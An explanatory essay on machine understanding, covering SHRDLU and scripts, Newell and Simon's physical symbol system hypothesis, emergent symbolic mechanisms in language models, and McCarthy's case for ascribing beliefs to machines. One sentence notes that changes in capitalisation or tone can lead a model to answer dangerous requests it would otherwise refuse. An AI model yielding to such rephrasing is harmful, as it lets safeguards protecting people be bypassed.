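Answering questions whose answers aren't stated is a good but limited test of understanding. ELIZA fails it, and so does a program that can only find the sentence containing the answer. SHRDLU passes it when the questions are about blocks. A user told it that they owned the blocks that weren't red but nothing that supported a pyramid. The box had a pyramid in it, so when the user asked whether they owned the box, SHRDLU said no. But the programmer can anticipate the questions. If a programmer writes into a script that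 customers who leave angry don't pay, and someone then asks whether the angry customer paid, the right answer may show only that the programmer understands restaurants.

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott complained that programmers could easily fool themselves with what he called wishful mnemonics. He argued that a researcher who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is begging the question. He advised calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it did some part of understanding. He thought Winograd had explored some of the complexity of language in real detail, but it bothered him that other people now took English-speaking programs for granted when nobody had written one.

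SHRDLU's procedure for clearing the top of a block keeps its meaning under McDermott's renaming, since it would still clear the block if it were called G0034. The label ANIMATE keeps much less of its meaning. When the user asked whether the table could pick up blocks, SHRDLU answered no because "pick up" needs a subject marked ANIMATE and the table was marked INANIMATE. If those labels were G0034 and G0035, all that would remain is a rule against putting certain nouns with certain verbs. Conceptual dependency falls somewhere between these two cases. Schank himself said that his basic acts meant nothing in the system apart from the inferences that followed from them. INGEST means whatever SAM could conclude from it, mainly that someone is now less hungry, which is quite a small part of what eating is.

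Herbert Simon made a similar point about ownership in 1977. SHRDLU determined whether someone owned a thing by checking its tag, so it could know what people owned without understanding what ownership is. This was a notable concession from Simon, who had announced "machines that think" twenty years earlier.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought the problem was more than missing facts. In the 1979 edition of *What Computers Can't Do*, he argued that people understand owning through buying, giving, borrowing and stealing, and understand those through the rest of human life. In his view, the blocks world was therefore not a small piece of the real world, and a researcher couldn't start with blocks, add restaurants and eventually arrive at common sense. Winograd had written in 1971 that the blocks were only a convenient place to study how grammar, meaning and reasoning work together, and that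 his language programs didn't depend on them. That is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't show that the method could be extended to ordinary conversation.

Dreyfus also proposed asking SAM whether the waitress walked forwards or backwards when she came to the table, and whether the customer ate with his mouth or his ear. Everyone who understands the hamburger story can answer these questions, but no script mentions them. Dreyfus reported that Schank agreed, in a 1977 talk at Berkeley, that a program needs more than a script to understand a restaurant visit and would have to know everything that people know. Schank was also unhappy that SAM couldn't tell how strange an event was. It treated a restaurant running out of food as no less odd than a customer eating the chef. Dreyfus's questions were the most damaging criticism because they used Schank's own test but asked about things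 he hadn't planned for. They count against SAM but don't settle what a program with far more knowledge could do.

Weizenbaum's objection, in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), was about feeling more than knowledge. He allowed that Schank's methods might represent the meaning of "Will you come to dinner with me this evening?", but he couldn't see how they would ever capture a shy young man's desperate longing for love in the same words. He admitted that this didn't prove it impossible. Plenty of people miss such longing too, and nobody concludes that they don't understand English, so the example is better evidence that understanding comes in degrees than that programs have none.

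Schank also reported a psychology experiment that his theory couldn't explain. Bower and two colleagues found that people who had read stories about visits to the dentist and visits to the doctor later mixed them up. Schank admitted that this was hardly surprising, but people who used a separate dentist script to understand the dentist story shouldn't confuse it with a story about a doctor. He concluded that people probably build their expectations from more general pieces of memory, such as what happens in waiting rooms. He added that AI researchers had overlooked the problem because their programs hardly remembered anything; SAM could read a hundred restaurant stories without learning anything more about restaurants.

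McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, distinguished the claim that a program understands stories from the claim that it explains how understanding works. The Yale work had conflated the two. McCarthy pointed out that a program, like a man who understands stories, isn't a theory of understanding. At best it illustrates a theory, and a useful theory has to include more than the claim that a certain program understands about restaurants. He couldn't decide whether this complaint applied to Searle or only to some of the AI researchers Searle was criticising. McCarthy thought programs could understand, so he could have accepted everything Schank claimed for SAM's answers and still asked what theory the program illustrated.

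### Winograd changes his mind

By 1986 Winograd no longer believed that computers could understand language. He explained why in *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, which he wrote with Fernando Flores. In one of their examples, someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes. When the person can't find it, the other speaker explains that it's in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true but useless, because what counts as water depends on why somebody is asking. A thirsty person and someone worried about damp would mean different things by the same question. No programmer can list all such purposes in advance, and Winograd and Flores thought that a program limited to any fixed set of objects and properties couldn't take account of anything its designers hadn't considered.

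They also argued that speaking means taking on commitments. A person who says "I'll move it" has made a promise and can be blamed for breaking it, but a computer can't be responsible for anything. They recommended building computers to help people communicate with each other.

Winograd's change of mind was less complete than it can sound. In 1973 he had already written that nobody can define "chair" exactly, and that a concept's meaning depends on its connections with all the others. He later gave up the hope of writing those connections down as procedures. The eggplant example is a strong argument against that hope, and the gravity story could have served just as well. The argument is much weaker against a program that acquires its background knowledge some other way. The argument about commitment is separate. A small child can't make a binding promise either but understands an offer of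 ice cream, so being unable to make commitments doesn't rule out understanding.

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text instead of relying on hand-written scripts. By 2019 they could correctly identify what "they" or "it" referred to in about 90 per cent of a standard set of sentences modelled on Winograd's sentence about the councilmen. Today's models answer questions about unstated events in stories on almost any subject, including Dreyfus's questions about the waitress.

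So Schank's test no longer separates people from machines, and people now argue about what passing it proves. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Marina Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) pointed out that a few good questions are enough to test a person because people misunderstand things in familiar ways. Someone who can explain a rhyme scheme can normally use it. One model they tested correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then filled a gap in an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme. Newer models may well get the poem right, but a correct answer from a machine is still good evidence of understanding only if the machine can also do the other things that a person who gave that answer could do.

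## What does the physical symbol system hypothesis claim, and does it still stand?

In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon argued that their programs and the human mind are both *physical symbol systems*, and that nothing can be generally intelligent without being one.

### Symbols that lead somewhere

Newell and Simon define a symbol as a physical pattern, such as a pattern of electric charges in a computer's memory. Symbols can be part of a larger structure called an expression, in which they are physically related, for example by being next to each other. The system also has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. It exists in a world that contains objects other than its own expressions.

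Suppose a computer controls the lamps in a house. Its memory holds the list (ON L2). The symbol L2 contains the address of another list, (KITCHEN PORT7), and PORT7 is the number of the wire to the kitchen lamp. The symbol ON contains the address of a routine that sends current down a wire.

An expression *designates* an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. L2 designates the kitchen lamp because the computer can use it to find the right wire and switch the lamp on. L2 would also designate the lamp if the computer could only use it to check whether the lamp was lit and then act on the answer.

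A system can *interpret* an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry that process out. The computer interprets (ON L2) by running the routine on the kitchen wire. "Interpretation" here means execution, and nobody has to work out what the list means.

Newell and Simon added five requirements, which they called requirements of completeness and closure.

| Requirement | In the lamp controller |
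|---|---|
| A symbol can designate any expression whatever. What a complex expression designates depends on its symbols and their arrangement. | L2 could just as well have led to the list for the hall lamp. Given what ON and L2 lead to, (ON L2) calls for switching on the kitchen lamp. |
| For every process the machine can carry out, some expression designates it. | The routine that copies lists has a symbol too, so a list can call for a copy. |
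| The machine has processes that can create any expression and change it in any way. | The computer can replace L2 with L5, or build (IF DARK (ON L2)). |
| Expressions last until something changes or deletes them. | (ON L2) is still in memory the next morning. |
| The number of expressions has essentially no limit. | The computer can keep adding lists, and extra memory makes room for more. |

Any general-purpose computer comes close to meeting this description, and Newell and Simon said that they weren't proposing a new kind of machine. But they thought designation had arrived surprisingly late, in 1956, with the addresses used in list processing. Formal logic had treated symbols as meaningless tokens in a game with rules. Alan Turing's theoretical machine of the 1930s had only marks on a tape, and the computers of the 1940s could store and run a program but still had nothing that stood for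 anything else.

### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is a single sentence: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action."

"Necessary" means that any system with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence, though size alone doesn't make it intelligent. "General intelligent action" means the range of intelligence that people show. In any real situation, the system can act to suit its ends and adapt to the demands of its environment, within some limits of speed and complexity.

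The hypothesis is easy to confuse with a weaker claim. If the brain obeys the laws of physics, a powerful enough computer could presumably simulate it and so be intelligent. That argument would work even if the brain contained no symbols. Newell and Simon were making a claim about how intelligent systems are organised, and they said explicitly that it went far beyond the argument from simulation.

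### A law like the cell doctrine

Newell and Simon called the hypothesis a "law of qualitative structure" and compared it to the doctrine that all living things are made of cells. The cell doctrine originally left open what was inside a cell, but it was very useful because biologists knew from it what to look for. Their other examples of such laws were plate tectonics, atomism and the germ theory of disease. They knew of no way to prove the hypothesis by logic, so they treated it as an empirical generalisation that could be false.

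Germ theory differs from the other comparisons because it allows exceptions. Many diseases have nothing to do with germs, and as Newell and Simon pointed out, this doesn't make the theory unimportant. But a single generally intelligent system that wasn't a physical symbol system would refute their own law's claim that being one is necessary for general intelligence. They deserve credit for making a claim that could be refuted this way, but it can be tested only if people can agree on what counts as a physical symbol system.

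Newell and Simon's evidence for sufficiency was twenty years of AI programs. Researchers had picked tasks that seemed to need intelligence and written programs to do them. The first chess programs counted as successes if they made legal moves with some sign of purpose, and within 10 or 15 years chess programs were competing with serious amateurs. Other programs interpreted scenes, understood some speech or wrote simple programs themselves. But each did only one kind of task, and the hypothesis is about *general* intelligence. Newell and Simon's best answer was that programs for different tasks repeatedly used the same components, such as ways of representing goals and matching patterns.

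Newell and Simon drew on psychology to argue that intelligence requires a physical symbol system. Programs that manipulated symbols had become the leading models of how people solve problems, form concepts and remember. They also argued that these models had no competitors, since behaviourists and Gestalt psychologists had not shown that their mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks. This was reasonable evidence in 1975, but it came from a single intelligent species, and the argument from the lack of competitors would fail if one appeared.

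### What follows for "symbol" and "goal"

If the hypothesis is true, the lamp controller literally has a symbol for the kitchen lamp. The symbol is a pattern of charges at a certain address, and the machine gets to the lamp by following it. The General Problem Solver's goals were stored expressions too. Since the hypothesis also covers people, a person's goals would be structures of the same general kind, held in the brain. The word "goal" would then apply to some programs as literally as it does to people.

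The definition of designation doesn't mention consciousness or anyone who assigns meanings. L2 gives the computer access to the lamp whether or not anyone looks at the program. Whether such access amounts to meaning is a separate dispute. An engineer can therefore check whether an expression designates something, but the definition also makes designation narrower than the ordinary idea of being about something. No system can affect Anna Karenina or respond to what she does, so it is hard to see how an expression could designate her rather than just other expressions. In *Physical symbol systems* (1980), Newell accepted that "symbol" was a technical term of the theory and that applying it to the symbols people use every day was a further hypothesis.

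The hypothesis doesn't settle which expressions are beliefs. The expression (ON L2) could be a command, a prediction or a record of what happened yesterday, depending on how the machine uses it.

### Too broad or too narrow

The float in a toilet cistern rises with the water and closes the valve. Through the float's position, the cistern's behavior depends on the water level, which is close to what designation requires. If that is enough to have symbols, then every brain has them, because nerve cells carry signals that depend on the world. The necessity claim would then be true but rule nothing out.

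Newell and Simon's hypothesis was about how the intelligent system itself is organised, and a similar defence against modern AI gives up that interesting part. It holds that today's neural networks run on ordinary computers, which are physical symbol systems, so their success can't count against the claim that intelligence requires such a system. But the symbols in this case are the computer's instructions and the numbers it multiplies, which is not the organisation Newell and Simon were describing.

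The five requirements are the right reply to the charge of being too broad. A cistern can't copy its float or combine it with another float to represent something new. But people may fail the requirements if they are applied strictly, although a person with a pencil and plenty of paper comes much closer to meeting them. Human memories fade and change when nothing has deliberately altered them, and it is far from obvious that the brain has anything like an address that can lead to any structure.

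Newell and Simon criticized rival psychological theories as vague enough to be given information-processing interpretations and so absorbed into their own. This didn't help their case, because a hypothesis that can absorb its rivals so easily is hard to test.

A sensible middle version of the hypothesis requires a system to have internal items that stand for other things, can stand for different things on different occasions, and combine into new structures in which each part keeps its role. The system may do all this imperfectly. Cisterns fail this test, and people probably pass it. Researchers can look for such items inside a network.

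### Rules that nobody stored

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Each unit adds up the signals it receives and sends out its own, and training adjusts the strengths to improve the network's answers. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland described a network that learned the past tenses of English verbs. It could add "-ed" to verbs it had not been trained on, although no part of it contained the rule "add -ed". *Connectionists*, who used such networks to explain thought, concluded that a rule can describe what a system does without being stored in the system.

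Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn answered the advocates of neural networks in 1988. They pointed out that anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A symbol system has this ability because it can put the same symbols in different places, whereas a network might learn one sentence and not the other. They thought a network that did have the ability might just be a symbol system built from unusual parts.

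*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) recounts that critics replied that some specialised networks were more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn had claimed, and people less systematic. But much later, with better designs, researchers still found that networks could train on perfectly systematic data and fail to generalise systematically.

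### A robot that collected cans

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought AI researchers should have started with movement and perception rather than reasoning. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) describes his robots, which had no central model of their surroundings and no stored plan. One of them, Herbert, wandered around the laboratory picking up empty drink cans. Its fingers closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between them. If a person put a can there, the hand grasped it and the arm drew back, just as if the robot had found the can itself. Brooks's slogan was that "the world is its own best model". Evolution had taken far longer to produce animals that could move and perceive than to give such animals the ability to reason, so he expected reasoning to be fairly simple to add once robots could move and perceive.

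Herbert is good evidence that useful behaviour in a messy building needs less representation than many AI researchers had supposed. It isn't a counterexample to Newell and Simon's hypothesis, because collecting cans isn't general intelligent action. A robot that had to decide where to look for cans next week, or whether to look at all, couldn't find the answer by checking the world as it is now. Brooks hoped his approach would extend to such decisions, but Herbert didn't show that it would.

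Nils Nilsson, who had worked on an earlier robot with explicit symbolic plans, reviewed the main objections to the hypothesis in *The Physical Symbol System Hypothesis* (2007). These were that symbols need grounding in the world, that intelligence needs non-symbolic processing, that brains don't compute, and that much apparently clever behaviour is "mindless". He thought the grounding objection overlooked designation, which already connects symbols to objects. He accepted that intelligent systems need some non-symbolic processing, mostly for perception and movement, but he knew of no system that reasoned, understood language or made complex plans by non-symbolic processing alone.

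That was a strong reply in 2007. Language models now do all of these things, so whether the reply still holds depends on what is going on inside them.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The strongest AI systems of 2026 are trained neural networks. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). It is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had run it through several independent checking programs, two of which come with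 a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided Claude for months, and doubts that current AI could have managed without him. Alpöge's guidance matters for judging how general Claude's intelligence is, but Nilsson had been asking for an example of reasoning, and Claude's work is plainly one.

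Newell and Simon's lecture also proposed a second law, that symbol systems solve problems by generating and modifying symbol structures until one passes a test. Claude's work with Lean partly fits this law, since a Lean proof is a symbol structure and Lean tests it. The programs that check the proofs are symbol systems as pure as the Logic Theorist. Claude, however, acquired its abilities through training, without a programmer writing its symbols and rules by hand.

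### Has the necessity claim failed?

*Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025), a survey of neuroscience and AI, concludes that intelligence is better modelled as something that emerges from neuron-like computation than as a discrete symbol system. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts language models with Newell's later program Soar, which explicitly stores and manipulates symbols. Language models hold information as vectors (long lists of numbers), yet even the early model GPT-3 solved school mathematics problems by writing out steps that resembled a person's symbolic reasoning.

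Griffiths and colleagues make the most careful case. Psychologists used to infer that people have symbols in their heads because people combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce endless new sentences and learn from few examples. Neural networks now do these things too. About 67 per cent of the sentences that GPT-2, an early model, produced had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data. Networks still make unsystematic mistakes, and a change in capitalisation or tone can lead a model to answer a dangerous request that it would otherwise refuse. But people are unsystematic too, and their knowledge of the world interferes when they judge whether an argument is valid.

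This undermines the old inference from behaviour to symbols, but it doesn't show that the networks contain no symbols. Griffiths and colleagues think the networks probably fall somewhere between implementing a traditional symbol system and making symbols unnecessary. They also point out that these networks learned from language, computer code and mathematics, which are all products of symbol systems. A network might imitate those products without containing a symbol system itself.

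### Symbols that training produced

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked inside Llama3-70B, a language model whose weights anyone can download. They gave it puzzles made of random words, so knowing which words usually go together was no help. Some puzzles followed the pattern ABA, so after "mango chair mango" and "river spoon river", "candle boat" should continue with "candle". Others followed the pattern ABB. The model got 95 per cent right.

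They found three groups of attention heads, which are components that move information from one place in the text to another. Heads in the early layers marked each word with its role, A or B. Heads in the middle layers predicted which role should come next. Heads in the later layers looked up the word that had that role in the unfinished example. Programmers call this lookup dereferencing, and the lamp controller uses it to get from L2 to the kitchen lamp's list.

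To test whether the roles affected the model's answers, the researchers compared pairs such as "mango chair mango" and "chair mango mango". Both end in "mango", which is an A in the first and a B in the second. When the researchers copied the activity of the relevant heads from one case into the other, the model's preference shifted towards the answer for the other pattern. When they disabled the most important heads, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling the least important heads in the same layers had no such effect until almost all were disabled.

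Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on similar puzzles to find out where such mechanisms come from. They swapped the internal pattern for A with the one for B and counted how often the network's answer changed to fit the other rule. The answer almost never changed in networks trained on 200 examples, but always did in those trained on 100,000. The number of rules also mattered. With a vocabulary of 100 items, the swap worked 5 per cent of the time in networks that had learned two rules and 95 per cent of the time in networks that had learned ten.

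They also trained networks on puzzles in which each item always played the same role. These networks solved similar puzzles almost perfectly, but the swap had almost no effect, so they had apparently found a shortcut that didn't need anything like a symbol. When the items changed roles, the networks with a small vocabulary failed. This is about as close as anyone has come to a direct, small-scale test of the necessity claim.

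The special design of language models isn't essential to passing the swap test. A plain network with no attention heads also passed every time, though Li and Webb don't know how. Their networks applied the rule to new items by a different method from Llama's, and the puzzles are tiny compared with a proof in number theory.

These results support the middle version of Newell and Simon's hypothesis. The roles A and B can stand for any word, the model uses them to get to the word, and changing them changes what the model does. The match is imperfect, since the roles in Llama carried some trace of the particular words, and Yang and colleagues say the mechanism only approximates symbol processing. Neither study shows that a network can name and call up each of its own processes, or keep an expression unchanged for as long as needed. A model that writes notes, rereads them and runs programs comes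 closer to meeting those requirements, much as a person does with a pencil.

So the necessity claim has not failed, but the evidence supports a weaker claim than the one in the 1975 lecture. Some abstract reasoning in neural networks depends on symbol-like structures, but nobody has shown that general intelligence always does. The sufficiency claim is harder to judge. Computers are much closer to general intelligence than they were in 1975, but mainly through training, and no program built by hand from explicit symbols has come close.

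Newell and Simon's reason for taking mental terms literally also applies to neural networks. Researchers can find a structure inside a model, change it and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. So far they have found structures that represent words in small puzzles. A structure that represented an outcome and steered the model towards it would be a goal in the same sense as the goals in the General Problem Solver, even though no programmer had put it there.

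## Why ascribe beliefs to a machine whose program is known?

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), McCarthy argued that talk of beliefs and wants is often the best way to express what people can find out about a machine, even when they have its complete program. Newell and Simon defended words like "goal" by pointing to structures inside a machine, but McCarthy's argument doesn't depend on finding such structures.

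### Legitimate, useful and required

In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, McCarthy (1983) gave the example of a bank customer who says the computer thinks he's overdrawn because it doesn't yet know about yesterday's deposit. By McCarthy's definitions, the ascription is legitimate if the computer, like a bank clerk, is acting on an out-of-date balance. It is useful because the customer then knows to try again tomorrow instead of ordering a new card.

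McCarthy doubted that ascribing beliefs is ever logically required, in the sense that the facts cannot be stated without it. An engineer with a printout of the computer's memory could describe its state without mentioning what it thinks, but the customer has no printout. McCarthy claimed that stating reasonably briefly what someone actually knows about a machine may require mental terms or "qualities isomorphic to them", which have the same structure under other names.

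He also expected an ascription to be informative, which means it has to distinguish the machine's present state from other states it could be in, or from the states of other machines. "It thinks I'm overdrawn" is informative because the computer could have had the right balance, while "The brick wants to stay where it is" is not, since there is nothing else the brick might have wanted.

### The six reasons

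McCarthy gave six reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program even when its full listing is available.

1. The listing doesn't show what state the program is in now. People usually can't observe that state directly, and beliefs and goals may be the easiest way to express what they can learn about it.
2. A simulation of the program and its surroundings might run a billion times too slowly, and people may not know enough about the surroundings to set it up. They may be able to predict the effects of a belief without any computer.
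3. Ascribing beliefs may let people reach general conclusions about the program that no finite number of simulations could establish.
4. The beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the listing.
5. They are probably close to what the designer had in mind. A programmer can often diagnose a fault as a false belief, then read only enough of the program to find out how it represents that belief and what caused it.
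6. The difference between two programs may be easiest to express as a difference in what they believe.

In a draft from May 1976, McCarthy had only the first five.

All six reasons come from limits on what people can find out and calculate, and engineers deal with such limits by working at higher levels of description. Someone writing in a high-level programming language can ignore the transistors because the program and its data completely determine the result. McCarthy admitted that mental descriptions of people are never complete in this way, and the same goes for machines. A cash machine with the right balance on record may still fail to dispense cash because a banknote has jammed. Ascribing beliefs to a machine can therefore supplement the program listing but not replace it.

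### The job that wouldn't run

In the 1970s, one computer often served many people. A time-sharing system, the program that divided the computer's time and memory among them, might stay in use for years while programmers made small changes to it. The people who repaired it had often not written it.

McCarthy imagined a user complaining that the system won't run his program, and listed four things the system might believe. He said that people can often test such hypotheses while understanding surprisingly little about how the system works. He didn't describe the tests, but they are easy to think of.

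| What the system may believe | A possible test |
|---|---|
| The user doesn't want to run anything. | Submit the job again and check whether it appears in the queue. |
| The user has just had a turn. | Wait an hour. If the job still doesn't run, the system may not be updating this belief. |
| The user has used up his quota of computer time. | Run the same program from a colleague's account. |
| The program needs something that isn't available. | Run a tiny program that needs almost no memory or equipment. |

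If the program runs from the colleague's account, the quota is the most likely cause, and the repairer can read only the part of the listing that deals with quotas. McCarthy later added that the system's author might be able to translate such beliefs into statements about the computer's memory, but that a user usually couldn't, even if he was a systems programmer by profession.

### Facts that people actually have

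In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) had already distinguished descriptions that could be true of the world from descriptions that people can use. They called a representation *metaphysically adequate* if the world could have that form without contradicting the facts of interest. A description of a gas as a huge number of moving particles meets this condition, and physicists use it to derive general laws. But people who want to know about the air in a room can't use this description, because they have only a thermometer and perhaps a pressure gauge.

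A representation is *epistemologically adequate* for a person or machine if it can be used in practice to express the facts that the person or machine actually has. A description of the world in terms of particles can't be used in practice to express even "John is at home". Ordinary language can express most of what people tell each other, but not what they know about how to recognise a particular face.

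McCarthy and Hayes considered treating a person as an automaton that moves from one internal state to another. Representing one person's knowledge this way might take 2 to the power of ten billion states, and nobody knows anyone well enough to list them. McCarthy wrote in 1979 that his paper might be summarised as the claim that an epistemologically adequate account of machines, especially future intelligent ones, needs mental concepts.

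John McCarthy thought programs, like people, would need concepts such as belief and knowledge. A program that plans trips has to get information from travel agents and airline reservation computers, so it must ascribe knowledge to them. It could then use a new reservation computer without knowing how that computer stores its data. It might even ascribe "a passive form of knowledge" to books.

In a simple case, the planner might need only a list of whom to ask about what. But it needs something closer to the concept of belief when its sources can be wrong. For example, if an airline has moved a flight from nine o'clock to eight and the travel agent hasn't heard, the planner has to keep the actual time separate from the time the agent would give.

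### Robots in the Game of Life

McCarthy's most ambitious argument is about robots that know the complete physics of their world, the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. The game runs on an endless grid of cells, each either on or off. At every step, a cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is on stays on only if two or three of its neighbours are on.

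Conway and Bill Gosper showed that patterns of these cells can act as general-purpose computers and copy themselves. McCarthy imagined many such patterns, which he called Life robots, programmed to study their world, communicate, and pursue goals cooperatively and competitively.

Each robot can know the rules and have a record of how the world began. The record is part of the world, so it seems to need a description of itself, then a description of that description, and so on. McCarthy avoided this regress by letting the robots read the same strip of cells both as a description of the world and as a description of the strip. With enough empty space for memory, a robot could work out any amount of its world's history.

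A robot inside the Life cellular automaton couldn't predict the future by simulating its world cell by cell, because the simulation would run slower than the world itself. No mathematical shortcut could predict every Life pattern either. If one existed, someone could build a robot that used it to predict its own next action and then did something else. McCarthy only sketched this proof, and said that the details would resemble the proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Some patterns are still easy to predict, such as ones that never change.

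McCarthy then claimed that a successful robot would need to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the others and predict that they would do what they believed would achieve their goals. He admitted that he had no idea how to prove this.

The sketched proof doesn't establish his conclusion. It rules out a method that works for every pattern, including the robot using it, but a robot could still predict one particular rival. If it knew the rival's program and ran faster, it could run a copy of that program and get the result before the rival does, without ascribing any beliefs. This won't work if the rival is just as fast, if the contents of its memory are unknown, or if the two robots try to simulate each other, because each simulation would have to include the other. The robot then needs a cruder method. Ascribing beliefs and purposes is an obvious choice, since the robots have goals, but a record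 of the rival's habits might sometimes work just as well.

McCarthy also argued that nobody could work out how the robots think from the rules of Life alone, because there are infinitely many ways to build a robot. He based this on what he called a "folk theorem", that large blocks of Life cells can simulate the cells of any other such grid world. A robot could get its psychology from its designer, from experience, from experiments on other robots or by calculating from the world's starting position. People are worse off because they don't have the complete physics or an exact starting position.

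He took the example to suggest that much of human mental structure is necessary for any successful problem-solver rather than an accident of evolution. This conjecture depends on the step he couldn't prove.

### Good and bad anthropomorphism

In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), written for *Psychology Today*, McCarthy defended some anthropomorphism, the ascription of human characteristics to things that aren't human, but he thought it silly to say "This terminal hates me!" and hit the terminal. An early draft discussed people who explained lightning by the moods of gods, whom they tried to placate. McCarthy estimated that after Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it took a hundred years for rods to fully replace prayer as protection for churches.

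McCarthy wrote that anthropomorphism is good when it says something that people can't say as conveniently in another way. That test is too weak, because "Zeus is angry" is a very convenient explanation of a storm. McCarthy's 1976 draft gives a better test. Explaining things by their purposes works for what people have designed or natural selection has shaped, but not for the rest of nature. This rules out explaining a storm by anger, but not ascribing hatred to a computer terminal, because people design terminals. In another version of the article, *The Little Minds of Thinking Machines* (1983), McCarthy wrote that people should ascribe no more mental qualities to a machine than its structure and behaviour warrant. An ordinary terminal treats everyone alike, so ascribing hatred to it is unwarranted.

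McCarthy's example of good anthropomorphism was an imaginary heating system that detects who is in a room and compromises between their preferences. It gives extra weight to people of high social rank, which it judges from how loudly they speak. Someone who finds the room too hot might suppose that the system is trying to cool it but a valve is stuck. They might instead suppose that it is keeping the room warm in case Grandpa comes in, has mistaken them for Grandpa, or has forgotten what they like. Each explanation suggests a different remedy, and even a child who couldn't read the technical appendix could say "Tell it Grandpa's not here now".

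### Dijkstra's objection

Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist who wanted programmers to prove their programs correct, thought that describing computers in human terms did damage. In *How do we tell truths that might hurt?* (1975), he called it "a symptom of professional immaturity". In *On Webster, Users, Bugs and Aristotle* (1982), he blamed the mathematician John von Neumann for bringing it into computing and said that AI researchers became "raving mad" at any suggestion that it might be unwholesome.

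Edsger Dijkstra knew how natural it was to anthropomorphize. In *On anthropomorphism in science* (1985), he described joining about a hundred other scientists to watch a film of an amoeba dividing. When the two halves finally separated, the audience sighed with relief, as if the halves had wanted to be free.

In *The fruits of misunderstanding*, Dijkstra (1983) complained specifically about talk of programs "believing" and "knowing" things. He gave his fullest argument against such talk in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (Dijkstra, 1988). People exist in time, he argued, so a programmer who thinks of a program as a person imagines it doing one thing after another. But a correct program has to work on every possible run, and there are far too many runs to imagine.

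Dijkstra wanted programmers to reason about a program's text without picturing the program running, and he illustrated this approach with a puzzle. Two opposite corners are cut off an eight-by-eight board, leaving 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes cover the board, if each covers two adjacent squares? Trying every arrangement would take far too long. But if the board is coloured like a chessboard, each domino covers one black and one white square. The missing corners were the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain, and the dominoes can't cover them. Dijkstra also suggested fining people at universities who used human terms for programs, at a quarter for undergraduates and five dollars for faculty.

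McCarthy had used the same puzzle in 1979 as an example of creativity, because the proof introduces colours that the problem doesn't mention. He also agreed that simulating a program case by case isn't enough, which was one of his reasons for ascribing beliefs. "The system never runs a job if it believes the user's quota is used up" covers every run without describing any of them, so mental terms don't force anyone to think step by step. But ascribing the belief doesn't prove that the statement is true, so somebody still has to prove it. Dijkstra's advice is better for a programmer designing the system, but it doesn't help a user whose job won't run and who has never seen the code.

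Dijkstra also argued in 1985 that people who describe a thing in human terms can't control which human associations the description brings with it. He wanted programmers to say "error" instead of "bug", because "bug" disguises that a programmer made the mistake. Saying "The system wrongly believes that he has just run" can also disguise the programmer's mistake. McCarthy tried to limit the associations by ascribing mental qualities one at a time, but he also warned that people easily fool themselves when they want to believe something.

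The charge of immaturity is weaker. On his blog, Wheeler (2013) cites experiments suggesting that people learn to program only if they understand that computers follow rules mindlessly. He observes that good programmers know this and that many of them still use human terms.

### Is it more than convenience?

A useful description can be false. Navigators can find their way by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth. There is no such sphere, but the method works because the Earth turns.

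It also helps to say that the time-sharing system believes the user's quota is used up, because this identifies a real cause of its refusal to run a job, while "This terminal hates me" does not. The system keeps a record of the quota and checks it before running a job, so if someone corrects the record, the job runs. The user can describe this cause as a belief even though they may not know what it looks like in the program listing.

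McCarthy made a similar point about the sentence "The dog wants to go out". It is useful because it is connected with the dog's behavior, with predictions about the dog, and with statements about its nervous system. It isn't shorthand for any one of these. There are many ways to tell that a dog wants to go out, so the sentence doesn't stand for one particular thing the dog did. Nor is it merely a convenient abbreviation, since the dog's owner doesn't know a longer statement that it could abbreviate.

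A critic can accept all this and still prefer "record" to "belief". "The system's record shows that his quota is used up" is just as useful and doesn't suggest a mind. McCarthy allowed for this by accepting terms isomorphic to mental ones, and the critic has a good case for the time-sharing system. "Record" is less adequate for a machine that can use the same information in many ways, including ways nobody foresaw. McCarthy wrote that if a machine may do something unexpected that people can later explain by a goal, they must say it is "trying" or use a synonym. The usefulness of a description can therefore show that something real is being described, but calling it a belief requires a further argument about what beliefs are.

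### Known weights, unknown workings

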